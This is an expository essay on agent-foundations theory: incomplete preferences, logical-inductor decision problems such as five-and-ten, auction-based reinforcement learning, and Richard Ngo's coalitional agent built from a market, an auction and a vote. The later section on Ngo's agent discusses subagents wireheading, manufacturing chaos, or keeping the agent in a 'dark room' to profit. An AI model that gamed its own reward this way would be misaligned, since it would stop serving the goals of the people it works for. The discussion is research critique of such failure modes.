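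The geometry behind Critch's theorem supports him. If an agent can randomize between plans, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that ends up with anchovy acts as if Leo's utility had at least two thirds of the weight, and one that ends up with pepperoni acts as if Leo's utility had at most two thirds. If the agent foresees its whole life and plans it all at once, choosing a plan amounts to choosing the weights.

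But a single plan doesn't reveal what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Petersen stresses that an agent's choices don't determine which other choices it would have found acceptable. An agent that chose anchovy might have chosen pepperoni without being indifferent between them, since a little extra anchovy might not settle the choice.

Observers can easily miss this difference. An agent that follows the Caprice rule would pay a cent to swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one if it knew it could then swap the anchovy for pepperoni for free. Anyone who saw only the first trade would conclude that the agent preferred anchovy to mushroom.

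*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a similar mistake in how AI developers collect data on human preferences. They usually make people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. In the paper's model, a person with competing utilities who has to pick anyway weighs those utilities differently from one choice to the next, so she seems to reason imperfectly even if she is fully rational. The paper concludes that a model of such people can't assume that their preferences are complete.

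Wentworth and Thornley also disagreed about how long a gap in an agent's preferences would last. Wentworth described the Caprice rule as a lazy way of completing one's preferences, because each choice between unranked options adds a new preference. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences move towards completeness, but said they would become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

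## Getting from prices to actions

A logical inductor has no preferences. A simple way to turn one into an agent is to give it a utility function, use its market prices to estimate the expected utility of each available action, and have it take the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that such an agent can make an obviously bad choice every day forever, even though no efficient trader can exploit its market.

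Traders earn money by correctly predicting what happens. To choose well, an agent also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a trader who predicts that correctly may never get paid.

### The five-and-ten problem

Each day, an agent finds a $5 note and a $10 note on a table and may take one of them. Let Aₙ be the amount it takes on day n and Uₙ its utility, which is Aₙ/10. The five is therefore worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent takes the five if

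E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10],

and otherwise takes the ten. Both expectations come from the market's prices that day.

A conditional price is the price of a bet that is called off if the condition turns out false. For example, a trader might charge 2 cents for a contract that pays the agent's utility in dollars if the agent takes the ten. If the agent takes the five, the trader returns the 2 cents and owes nothing.

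Garrabrant imagines a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the five and almost nothing if it takes the ten. No other trader has enough money to move these prices. The agent compares the two figures and takes the five. The trader's bet on the five was correct and its bet on the ten lapses, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

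Suppose a second trader knows the contract on the ten is underpriced and buys it for 2 cents. It would make 98 cents if the agent took the ten. But the agent takes the five, so the second trader gets its 2 cents back. The second trader never gets rich enough to correct the price, however often this happens.

The logical induction criterion does not rule this out. A logical inductor calculates a conditional price by dividing one price by another. Since the agent never takes the ten, a share that pays $1 if it does might cost a tenth of a cent. A share that pays the agent's utility if it takes the ten should cost the same, but might cost a fiftieth of that. Dividing the second price by the first gives an expected utility of 0.02 instead of 1. Yet the second price is wrong by less than a tenth of a cent, and if both prices shrink fast enough, no efficient trader can make unlimited money from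 the error.

In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat noted that this example can be fixed, because the agent can prove that the ten is worth 1. If the market's prices always obeyed propositional logic and gave full value to everything already proved, the conditional price would be right. But the example stands in for harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalize from experience.

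Another reader asked whether it was realistic to worry about a trader with nearly all the wealth. Eisenstat replied that the detailed behavior of logical inductors is very hard to analyze, so researchers often have to assume the worst. He expected similar problems in very capable agents to the ones found this way, but called the question difficult.

### Trying each action now and then

The usual fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant changes the agent's rule so that it takes the five if the market's probability that it will do so is below some small ε, and the same goes for the ten. Otherwise, the agent compares expected utilities as before.

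Let ε be 1%, and suppose the agent has settled on the five. The price of "the agent takes the ten" falls below a cent, so the agent takes the ten. The market comes to price this sentence very close to the threshold, as it does with other sentences about its own prices. The agent therefore takes the ten on about one day in a hundred, and no efficient trader can predict which. On each of those days, the pessimistic trader pays a dollar on every contract it sold for 2 cents. Eventually that trader goes broke, and the agent takes the ten on all but about 1% of days.

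One reader hoped to get this benefit without the experiments by funding traders who would bet that every action had at least a small chance of happening. Eisenstat answered that this would not cost the pessimist any money, because the pessimist's bets are called off unless the agent actually takes the ten.

Real experiments can be disastrous. If every decision includes the option to drive off a bridge, an agent that tries it 1% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand decisions.

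Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action may have different effects when the agent takes it as an experiment than when it takes it deliberately, especially if someone is trying to predict the agent. Suppose the agent keeps the note it takes and also gets a bonus of $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the five".

| What the agent usually takes | Price of "the agent takes the five" | Note | Bonus | Total on a usual day |
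|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five | 99 cents | $5 | $99 | $104 |
| The ten | 1 cent | $10 | $1 | $11 |

The agent would get $104 a day if it made a habit of taking the five, but it learns to take the ten and gets $11. The market can't predict when the agent will experiment, so the bonus on a given day is the same whether or not it does. In the agent's experience, the ten therefore always brings $5 more than the five would have.

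This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to leave some money behind. Here the predictor is the agent's own market.

The same flaw can destroy cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent's opponent is about equally capable and tries to do whatever it predicts the agent will do. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict it and cooperates, so defection looks profitable. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent learns to predict this and defects too.

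### A secret the agent already knows

A better predictor would solve the bonus problem because it could foresee experiments, but Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent gets a bonus only if the coin lands heads. The bonus is up to $100, depending on how sure the predictor is that the agent would have taken the five on tails.

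An agent that always takes the ten gets $10. An agent that takes the five on tails and the ten on heads gets $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. But an agent that has seen tails has no reason to give up the ten, and one that has seen heads can't change what it would have done on tails. So the agent learns to take the ten every time.

Garrabrant's couple, who stuck with Atlanta after losing the California job, avoided this kind of loss by following the plan they would have made earlier. A Bayesian can do the same by returning to her prior, the probabilities she held before she saw any evidence, and choosing the plan that looks best under it. Garrabrant said a logical inductor has no comparable prior, and he didn't know how to combine this method with logical uncertainty.

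Similar cases come up in ordinary life. A poker player who bets only on good hands reveals that his hand is good whenever he bets, so he has to bet on some bad hands too. Similarly, someone who refuses to answer questions only when she has a secret reveals that she has one by refusing.

### Selling the right to act

A rich pessimist can keep the agent from taking the ten without losing money, because its opinion is never tested. Suppose instead that traders bid for the right to act, and the winner keeps whatever reward follows. An optimist could then bid $9 for the right to act and take the ten. To make the agent take the five instead, the pessimist would have to bid more than $9 for something worth $5. If it had to pay its own bid each time, it would run out of money.

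Such auctions are older than logical induction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces them to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid to act and the winners pay the rules that acted just before them. A rule can therefore earn money by helping a later rule succeed, even if its own action brings no reward.

Holland's system did not conserve money, which could cause inflation. Jürgen Schmidhuber fixed this in 1987, but in his system agents could steal from one another. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) presented a machine called Hayek, in which the right to act is property. One agent at a time owns the world and sells it to the highest bidder. The buyer performs its action and collects any reward, plus whatever the next buyer pays.

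Baum expected three benefits from this. The price of acting would come to match the future reward from a given agent's action, the agent with the highest estimate would act next, and a new agent could enter only if it was more useful than its direct competitors. He tested the machine on puzzles in which it had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving blocks between other stacks. Given simple features and some reward for partial progress, it learned to solve any such puzzle efficiently (Baum 1999, *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*).

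In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version of the machine and gave it a memory. They compare acting in a partially observable world to following directions to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second. If the lights look the same, you have to remember whether you have already passed one.

Kwee and colleagues tested the machine in a small maze with food in the middle. It could start on the left or the right, and on the way it passed through one of two squares that looked identical. It had to go east in one and west in the other, so they added a single bit of memory that agents could set to 0 or 1. After about 1,000 attempts, the machine had learned to set the bit before reaching the ambiguous square. Its population of agents, which had at times exceeded 1,000, had shrunk to eight. All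 eight, including those that only set the bit, bid 100, the full value of the food. Setting the bit earned no food, but the next agent paid for the right to act once the bit was correct.

The machine did much worse on the block puzzles. Five hand-written agents could copy stacks of up to 30 blocks, but when the machine had to find its own agents, it typically got stuck at five blocks. Even the hand-written agents progressed much more slowly when the machine could add new ones, probably because the new agents always won the auctions. Kwee and colleagues also found the original system hard to reproduce and its settings hard to tune.

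### A round of bidding

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that such an economy can choose well, provided its bidders have learned what their actions are worth. They changed the auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own, which removes the incentive to bid less than the right to act is worth. They also gave each bidder at least one clone that can perform the same action, so that it always faces a close competitor.

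Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with a $5 note on the floor and a closed door with a $10 note behind it. It has time either to pick up the five or to open the door and take the ten. Two bidders can pick up the five, two can open the door, and two can take the ten once the door is open. Partway through learning, a round might go like this:

| Situation | Bids | Winner pays | Winner receives | Profit |
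|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed | Open the door: $7 and $6. Take the five: $5 and $5 | $6 | $8 from the next winner | $2 |
| Door open | Take the ten: $9 and $8 | $8 | $10 note | $2 |

Opening the door earns no reward, but the opener makes $2 because another bidder will pay for an open door. The losing clones could also profit by bidding more, so bids rise until acting costs $10 at both steps. Those bidding for the $5 reward can't match that price without losing money.

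Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every bidder to bid the total reward expected if it acts now and the best bidder acts at every later step. This means that no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. The highest bidder is then always the one that should act, so the group maximizes expected reward even though each bidder pursues only its own profit. In this sense the group is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function comes from the environment's rewards.

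Without clones, the only bidder that can take the ten when the door is open has no rival and pays nothing. The opener therefore earns nothing and stops bidding, and the robot picks up the five. Something similar happened in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the group had to cross a row of positions to reach a single reward at the far end. Without clones, the group never learned the best policy. Under two of the three payment rules they tried, the bids fell almost to zero.

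Under the third rule, the winner paid the second-highest bid, but the previous winner received the highest. No bidder paid the difference, so a winner could bid far too much without having to pay that amount. This produced a price bubble in which the bidder for stepping backward outbid the bidder for stepping forward. With clones, the best results came from the rule in the robot example, where the previous winner receives exactly what the next one pays.

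The theorem also allows bad equilibria. Chang and colleagues describe a bidder whose action is worth 1 but who bids 100, while a bidder whose action is worth 2 bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to displace it. Clones would have to pay 100 too, so they don't remove this equilibrium, but they make bidders less likely to learn such bids. If the task has a limited number of steps, the good equilibrium is the only one left after we repeatedly discard bids that are sometimes worse than another bid and never better.

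### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) combines the auction with ideas from logical induction. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It bids the promised amount, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent tests the highest bidder by following its recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

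A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 per test, until it can no longer afford to win. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects only if the hypothesis's total shortfall in tests keeps growing. "Take the ten, which pays 1" always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

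Oesterheld and colleagues took the focus on efficiently computable hypotheses from logical induction, along with a standard that applies only in the long run. They don't require random exploration or conditional prices for untaken actions. If their agent can efficiently compute the expected rewards of the available lotteries, it learns to do at least as well as the best one. The agent therefore maximizes expected reward in these easy cases, but Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether its estimates can be as coherent as a logical inductor's prices.

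### Beliefs that come true when held

A 2026 LessWrong sequence questions whether Garrabrant's agent is making a mistake when it takes the five. On this view, the agent prefers the five because of the order in which the logical induction algorithm lists its traders. The sequence draws on the idea in *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* that a language model's outputs are actions through which its predictions affect the world.

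Imagine a machine that takes the five if the market's price for "the machine takes the five" is above 50 cents, and otherwise takes the ten. The sentence comes true if the market believes it. The sequence defines an action as a statement of this kind, one that happens when the predictor believes it will. (Garrabrant's exploring agent does the reverse when it experiments, since it takes an action because the market thinks it won't.)

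The order in which the traders are listed can determine which note this machine takes, whereas accurate prediction can't, because either prediction would make itself true. Suppose one trader buys a share of "the machine takes the five" at any price up to 80 cents, then buys less as the price rises, stopping at 90 cents. Another sells a share at any price down to 20 cents, then sells less as the price falls, stopping at 10 cents. As before, the algorithm gives the second trader on the list a weight of 1/4 and the fourth a weight of 1/16.

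| Second on the list | Fourth on the list | Price of "the machine takes the five" | What the machine takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | The seller | 87.5 cents | The five |
| The seller | The buyer | 12.5 cents | The ten |

Whichever trader is first on the list makes money, and the other gradually goes broke. The machine keeps taking the same note, and its market predicts correctly. The sequence calls such effects of the traders' order "inductive biases" and suggests that they give an agent something like a character.

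A reviewer objected that this treats whatever an agent does as what it prefers. The sequence replies that if preferences are just a concept for predicting actions, there is no other kind of preference. If some part of the agent disagrees with its behavior, a wealthy trader will push up the price of taking the ten, and that trader may eventually win.

This interpretation suits the machine in the table, which never compares the two notes. It suits Garrabrant's agent less well. That agent compares expected utilities and takes the five only because its market wrongly values the ten at almost nothing. If it takes the ten often enough, it changes its habit. Taking the five therefore doesn't show that the agent prefers it, just as avoiding a good restaurant because of a false rumor about food poisoning doesn't show that someone dislikes the food.

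The sequence defines a goal as a statement that the predictor considers likely and whose likelihood depends on the predictor's beliefs about its own actions. "The lamp will be on tonight" may be a goal of a machine that expects to press the switch. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is not a goal, because it doesn't depend on anything the machine does. But the definition seems to include side effects. A robot that expects to walk across town can predict that its battery will run down, and this depends on its actions as much as reaching its destination does.

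The sequence acknowledges that its definition of an action is also too broad. For instance, if a bank's customers watch the market's prices, a high price on "the bank will fail" might cause the bank to fail. This would count as an action, although the machine hasn't done anything. The sequence proposes drawing a boundary between the machine and its surroundings, using a statistical tool called a Markov blanket. It aims to build on *agents as webs of beliefs*, Richard Ngo's framework in which an agent's beliefs usually fit with related beliefs but need not all fit together.

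### Choice disappears, and the work does not

The sequence raises two further difficulties for its own approach. The first is that an agent would have less and less choice as it approached ideal rationality. If an action is a kind of belief, then deciding what to do may just mean being unsure how one's own beliefs will settle. A logical inductor's prices settle in the long run, so this uncertainty fades.

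Ngo suggested looking for choice in probabilistic logic, an older theory and a forerunner of logical induction. Its reasoners are always very slightly uncertain about their own beliefs, and more than one set of beliefs can satisfy its conditions. The sequence proposes that an agent's freedom might consist in this range of possible beliefs, but it doesn't yet include a decision theory based on the idea.

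The second difficulty is that a real thinker's biases save her effort, because she never considers most hypotheses. The order of the traders was supposed to represent these biases, but the algorithm eventually has to run every trader. It can't safely skip even a trader with a tiny weight, since a tiny fixed fraction of unlimited gains is still unlimited.

The requirement also forces the market to learn things that hardly seem worth the effort. An efficient trader has enough time on day n to compute the nth binary digit of π, so in the long run the market must get that digit right on day n. According to the sequence, a sensible reasoner would give the digit a 50% chance of being 1 until there was some reason to compute it.

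To reduce the work, the sequence suggests protecting the market only against simple traders and listing the simplest first. If "simple" means having a short program, the market would probably still have to learn the digits of π, because a short program can compute them.

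## Ngo's coalitional agent: bets, auctions and votes

In the auctions of Baum and his successors, subagents compete for rewards from outside the agent. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, has sketched an agent whose traders also decide what counts as a reward. They bet on what the agent will observe, bid for control of its actions, vote on its values, and merge to save effort. Ngo says he took most of these ideas from other people, especially Garrabrant and Demski. His proposal covers more of an agent than any other in this line of work, but he has proved very little of it.

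### One trader's money

The agent contains a prediction market, an auction for actions and an election for values, and each trader can take part in all three. A trader earns money by correctly predicting what the agent will see, hear or feel, and by taking actions that bring rewards or raise the agent's expected future value. The trader spends money on bids to control the agent for the next few steps, on votes about which actions to reward and which states of the world to value, and on its own computation. New traders keep joining, as in logical induction, and simpler ones tend to come first.

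Ngo gives no numbers, so suppose the agent is a woman who lives by the sea, and one of her traders specializes in sailing.

| What the sailing trader does | Change | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the day | | $100 |
| Buys 40 shares in "it will be windy this afternoon" at 50 cents, and it is windy | +$20 | $120 |
| Wins the auction for control of the afternoon | −$15 | $105 |
| Takes her sailing and collects the reward | +$25 | $130 |
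| Pays for its computation | −$3 | $127 |
| Buys votes for valuing time on the water | −$10 | $117 |

The trader has used its knowledge of the wind to gain influence over what she wants. If its votes succeed, sailing will bring a larger reward next time, which will pay for more votes. A trader that kept voting for stamp collecting but never predicted anything well or earned a reward would soon run out of money for votes.

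Ngo expects the winners to vote for values stated in the concepts they already use. The sailing trader uses concepts like winds and tides, and it would have to pay for extra computation to use others. An agent's values should therefore mostly use the same concepts as its successful predictions and skills.

Suppose a rowing trader also spends $3 a day on forecasting the wind. It could merge with the sailing trader so that they make the forecast only once. Ngo considers merging the hardest part of the model, because how two traders can merge depends on how each works internally. Kelly bettors can pool their money without changing their total bet, but the sailing and rowing traders would also have to agree on where to take her and what to vote for.

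They could instead trade forecasts. This is hard for people, because a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they don't need to pay for it. A reader noted that an artificial agent could let a copy of the buyer inspect the forecast, then erase the copy's memory if the two sides didn't agree on a price.

### What a rich trader can get away with

Suppose the sailing trader becomes rich enough to buy the votes needed to make each tap of the table worth $20. It could then spend every day winning control, tapping the table and collecting the money. AI researchers call this kind of behavior wireheading, after the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's pleasure centers.

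Ngo's reply to this objection was that any trader can tap a table, so rivals would notice the easy $20 and bid for control until acting cost about that much. To keep making money, the rich trader would have to reward something only it could do, which is harder to arrange. The other traders could still earn money from predictions.

The critic answered that a trader with most of the money could keep paying. I think that's right if its rivals are poor enough. If none of them has more than $5, the rich trader can win control for slightly more than $5 and make almost $15 on every tap. The critic saw only two real remedies, neither attractive: random experiments, or gifts of money to random traders.

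Ngo also suggested that each additional vote should cost a trader more, perhaps through quadratic voting, where ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. But a trader with $100 could then split into a hundred traders with $1 each and get a hundred votes instead of ten. Traders that merged to save computation would lose votes.

Ngo would rather adjust the model to make wireheading rare than rule it out completely, because people do something like it. For example, someone who joins a cult may then look for evidence that the cult is right. The critic also wanted a source of reward that the traders couldn't vote to change. Ngo would represent a built-in human desire, such as the desire for status, by giving a lot of money to a simple trader that pursues it.

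Another worry was that a trader could take control, cause chaos that only it could predict, and profit by betting on the results. It might also keep the agent in a dark room, where every prediction is easy. Ngo answered that most other traders would vote to give the dark room a very low value, so the plan would work only for a trader that already had a large share of the wealth. The same answer partly applies to chaos. The trader would have to outbid the others for control, and they could learn not to bet on events it controlled, but it would profit at their expense until they did.

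The payments may also be circular, because traders earn money for raising the agent's expected future value, which presumably depends on the market's prices. A trader that acted and moved the prices at the same time might be paid for an improvement that existed only in the prices. Ngo's sketch has no rule against this.

### Two people, one utility function

In March 2025 Ngo published a longer argument for agents of this kind, which he calls coalitional. He wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, in which the same principles describe the parts of a person's mind, the person, her company and her country. Such a theory has to explain how agents combine into larger ones, and he thinks expected-utility maximization explains this badly.

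Suppose Alice and Bob care only about how many cakes they each get, and each values a second cake as much as the first. If they merge into a single expected-utility maximizer, then by Harsanyi's theorem it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so anyone who offers it an extra crumb of cake can persuade it to give them all to Bob. As with Ann and Ben's bakery, it can't strictly prefer a coin toss, and the loser of a toss would want to back out anyway. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but it can't do that while maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities.

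One reader thought that Alice and Bob should be happy with equal weights if they really value cakes this way, because the merged agent can give every cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose the agent has $2 a day, and a coin toss decides each morning whether cakes cost $1 for Alice and $2 for Bob or the reverse. Dividing the money equally gives each of them an average of three quarters of a cake a day, while spending it all on whoever's cakes are cheaper that day gives each an average of one. If they valued a second cake less than the first, suitable weights would lead the agent to divide the cakes.

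Ngo agreed, but said the arrangement fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to supply her, since Bob may then agree to give her a higher weight. If it turns out that Bob's cakes will always be cheaper, she has nothing more to gain and may leave. A friend of hers could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her.

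Another reader argued more generally for a single utility function. Two agents that merge should want a Pareto optimal result, which, as in Critch's proof, means maximizing some weighted sum of their utilities. They may first need to toss a coin to choose the weights.

Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse handles some decisions and they can't always consult each other, their choices will sometimes clash, which isn't Pareto optimal. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who promises to give the other's wishes their proper weight. But the other spouse would be foolish to agree, because the dictator would have no incentive to keep the promise. Ngo thinks countries put up with the waste of democratic competition for the same reason.

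This seems to me the real disagreement with Wentworth and Lorell, who argued that subagents can all gain by signing contracts until they jointly have a utility function. Ngo doubts that the parties can foresee enough to write such contracts, or trust each other to keep them, though he doesn't dispute the gains.

Two AI systems might solve the problem of trust by supervising the construction of a single replacement, so that both know what code it runs, and then giving it everything they own. Ngo thinks this works only for systems whose code contains an explicit utility function, which neural networks usually lack. This approach could also encourage a worse kind of lie, in which Alice claims that she gets furious without cake and then has herself rebuilt to make the claim true.

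### Procedures that reward honesty

Subagents usually have to ask about each other's utilities, and any of them could lie. Ngo therefore wants them to agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one in which each subagent does best by being honest. They could bargain over which procedure to use, which is easier than bargaining over outcomes because a procedure also covers decisions nobody has thought of yet.

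His main example is dividing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. In fact, this method protects honest people, but the cutter can sometimes gain by being dishonest. Suppose Alice likes the chocolate and vanilla halves of a cake equally, and she knows that Bob likes only chocolate. If she cuts it into pieces she considers equal, she gets half of its value to her. She could instead put 51% of the chocolate on one plate and everything else on the other. Bob would take the first plate, and she would get about three quarters of the value.

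One economically minded reader thought that requiring honesty achieved very little. The revelation principle, a standard result, implies that any procedure in which people lie can be converted into an honest one by adding a go-between who asks for the truth and then lies on their behalf. The reader suggested looking at how much the parties lose to transaction costs, and defining a coalition by whether its results are Pareto optimal.

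This shows that incentive-compatibility alone isn't enough to identify which procedures make a group into an agent. I don't think it refutes Ngo's point, though, because a go-between needs to be trusted as much as a dictator does, and the marriage example was about what to do when nobody is trusted that much.

### Why three mechanisms

Ngo also arrives at the coalitional agent by starting from active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes the brain as a hierarchy in which higher levels predict the signals from lower ones. When a prediction and a signal disagree, the brain can change the prediction or act to make it come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that changing the world is easier than changing the prediction.

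The theory includes little about what happens when goals compete, so Ngo divides the hierarchy into subagents, which he defines as clusters of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. A stricter standard of consistency gives smaller subagents, which might range from a whole ideology down to a few beliefs and desires about one object.

Active inference usually combines conflicting predictions by averaging them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose two equally confident subagents think a walk to the harbor will take 10 and 20 minutes. The average is 15, but the second subagent can raise it to 20 by claiming 30. In a prediction market, it could do this only by making bets it expected to lose. A market also lets subagents specialize and rewards them for correcting inconsistencies, as logical induction does, so Ngo uses a market for predictions.

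Ngo objects to using a market to choose actions, even if actions are a kind of prediction. He argues that a subagent that expects the woman to go sailing can profit by predicting any part of the trip, such as a wet coat by noon, whereas one that wants her to go must arrange every part. She has to pack the sails, drive to the harbor and untie the boat, and any two of these are useless without the third. Because one plan has to control many actions at once, Ngo has subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans and collect the rewards, an approach he takes from the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues.

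Ngo suspects that an auction would keep the bidders honest, because a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects. One reader replied that a subagent might overbid if misleading its rivals now would bring it more reward later. It might also bid too little, which Chang and colleagues' second-price rule was meant to prevent. Several traders that want to go sailing might do better to pool their bids than to compete. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* suggests another way to divide control, by splitting the state of the world into several "goods" so that subagents can specialize.

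Neither bets nor auctions can settle what to value. A bet on the afternoon's wind pays out once the wind is known, but a market in values could never pay out, because no event will prove friendship more valuable than sailing. Ngo therefore puts values to a vote.

### Drawing one ballot

Ngo takes the voting rule from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021). Newberry and Ord imagine that a person unsure which moral theory is right has a parliament in her head, where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates negotiate, and then each votes for one option. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, as if someone drew a single ballot at random. One advantage is that a majority can't outvote the same minority every time.

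Without negotiation, a voter has no reason to lie. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome, so a voter does best by naming their favorite. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, drawing a ballot is essentially the only rule that never gives voters a reason to lie and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another.

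Negotiation can make everyone better off, but it also creates reasons to cheat. Suppose Ann and Ben each have one vote on the future of their bakery. Each still values their own favorite plan at 1, the other's plan at 0, and carrying on at 0.6.

| Ann votes for | Ben votes for | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | Selling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carrying on | Carrying on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
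| Expanding | Carrying on | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Carrying on | Selling | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Ann and Ben both gain if they agree to vote for carrying on. But each expects more from voting for expanding, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they need some way to enforce their agreement. Ngo hopes that many such deals would gradually build small coalitions into larger ones. If so, the problem of enforcement, which he raised against utility maximizers, comes up again at every level.

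Ngo himself points out another weakness: voters can gain by taking extreme positions before they negotiate. This could happen in an example from Newberry and Ord, where Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% of her credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. The first theory favors the pie, which she would enjoy most. The second favors the linguine, the third favors the curry, and the fourth accepts either the linguine or the curry.

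Suppose the human-welfare delegates value the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.9 and the curry at 0. If the no-pork delegates plan to vote for the linguine, the human-welfare delegates expect 0.85 from voting for the pie and only 0.81 from switching to the linguine. They therefore stick with the pie, and Kira has a 40% chance of eating pork. But the no-pork delegates could threaten to vote for the curry, which they like as much as the linguine. The human-welfare delegates would then expect only 0.67, so they would agree to give up the pie if the no-pork delegates went back to the linguine. The threat thus removes any chance that Kira eats pork.

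The vote produces a probability distribution instead of a single winner. Ngo wants to rate plans more highly the closer their expected results come to this distribution, but he hasn't specified how to measure the distance.

### The conjecture

Ngo's main conjecture, which he calls the coalitional agency hypothesis, is that expected-utility maximizers who bargained ideally over how to make decisions together would often agree on something like his combination of market, auction and vote. One could then call the market's prices the group's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals.

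Ngo cites Critch's theorem as evidence that bargaining tends to produce prediction markets. In the theorem, the owners of a machine gain or lose influence according to how well they predict what it observes. This support is rather weak, because Critch's owners agree in advance on a complete policy and tell each other the truth about their beliefs. Ngo thinks real subagents can't do either, which is why he turned to procedures.

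The parts of the agent are on very different footings:

| Part | What is defined and proved | What Ngo is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Market for predictions | No efficient trader exploits a logical inductor | The guarantee survives when the traders also act and vote |
| Auction for actions | An agent can learn to choose well when rewards come from outside | It still can when its own traders vote on the rewards |
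| Vote on values | Drawing a ballot rewards honesty if nobody makes deals | Deals will build useful coalitions |
| Merging | Nothing | Traders with similar computations can combine and save money |
| The whole agent | Nothing | Utility maximizers would bargain their way to it |

Whether the whole agent maximizes expected utility is also an open question. A fixed set of voters choosing between lotteries might violate the independence axiom, or might bargain to a compromise consistent with a single utility function. Because successful traders gain votes, the agent's values can also change as it learns, whereas an expected-utility maximizer keeps the same utility function.

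### Does a mind need a coalition?

One critic objected that many capable agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. An approximation to AIXI (an idealized agent that plans with unlimited computing power) learned various games from scratch using a single reward signal.

The critic grants that many agents have parts, but doubts that the parts bargain. A Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some of which sting while others digest or reproduce. They fit together so well that one can predict the colony's behavior without knowing that it is a colony. The critic expects that subagents under enough pressure to perform will become parts of a machine with a single purpose.

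Ngo replied that his theory doesn't require every subagent to be made of further subagents. At the bottom there might be one whose only goal is to pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He doesn't object to calling this a utility maximizer. Larger subagents face problems that require them to invent new concepts, and he thinks the usual theory doesn't explain how an agent does that.

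A medieval Christian whose main goal is to get her soul into heaven may come to believe that souls and heaven don't exist. Her utility function doesn't specify whether she should drop the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding pain in this life.

Ngo also thinks a mind benefits from parts that don't share concepts. One subagent might devise a clever, complicated plan that another can't follow but has good reason to think will fail, because plans like it usually do. If a single framework absorbed both subagents, it would probably lose some of what the second one knew. The chess program Stockfish can ignore the usual rules of thumb because it has calculated so many lines of play. Ngo expects coalitional agents to become more like AIXI once they can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess. He would call them superintelligent well before that point.

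The critic's last point was that coalitions are unstable, since the subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo answered that this is far from Pareto optimal. That is true for Ann and Ben, who would each get 0.5 from a random leader and 0.6 from carrying on. It isn't true for Alice and Bob when their cakes are equally expensive, because no arrangement gives either of them more without giving the other less. Drawing a ballot also picks a leader at random, though only for one vote, so the advantage of Ngo's system must come from the deals made beforehand.

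The critic later lost some confidence in the classical model, partly after talking to Ngo, but still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

Other readers doubted that one theory could work at every scale. Evolution has made the cells of a body cooperate almost completely because they live or die together, but it favors some competition among the members of a village, who can prosper at each other's expense. A theory that ignored this difference would miss much of what we want to predict. One suggestion was that an agent plans about as far ahead as it is safe from being replaced. For example, a company can invest for ten years only if no rival can bankrupt it sooner.

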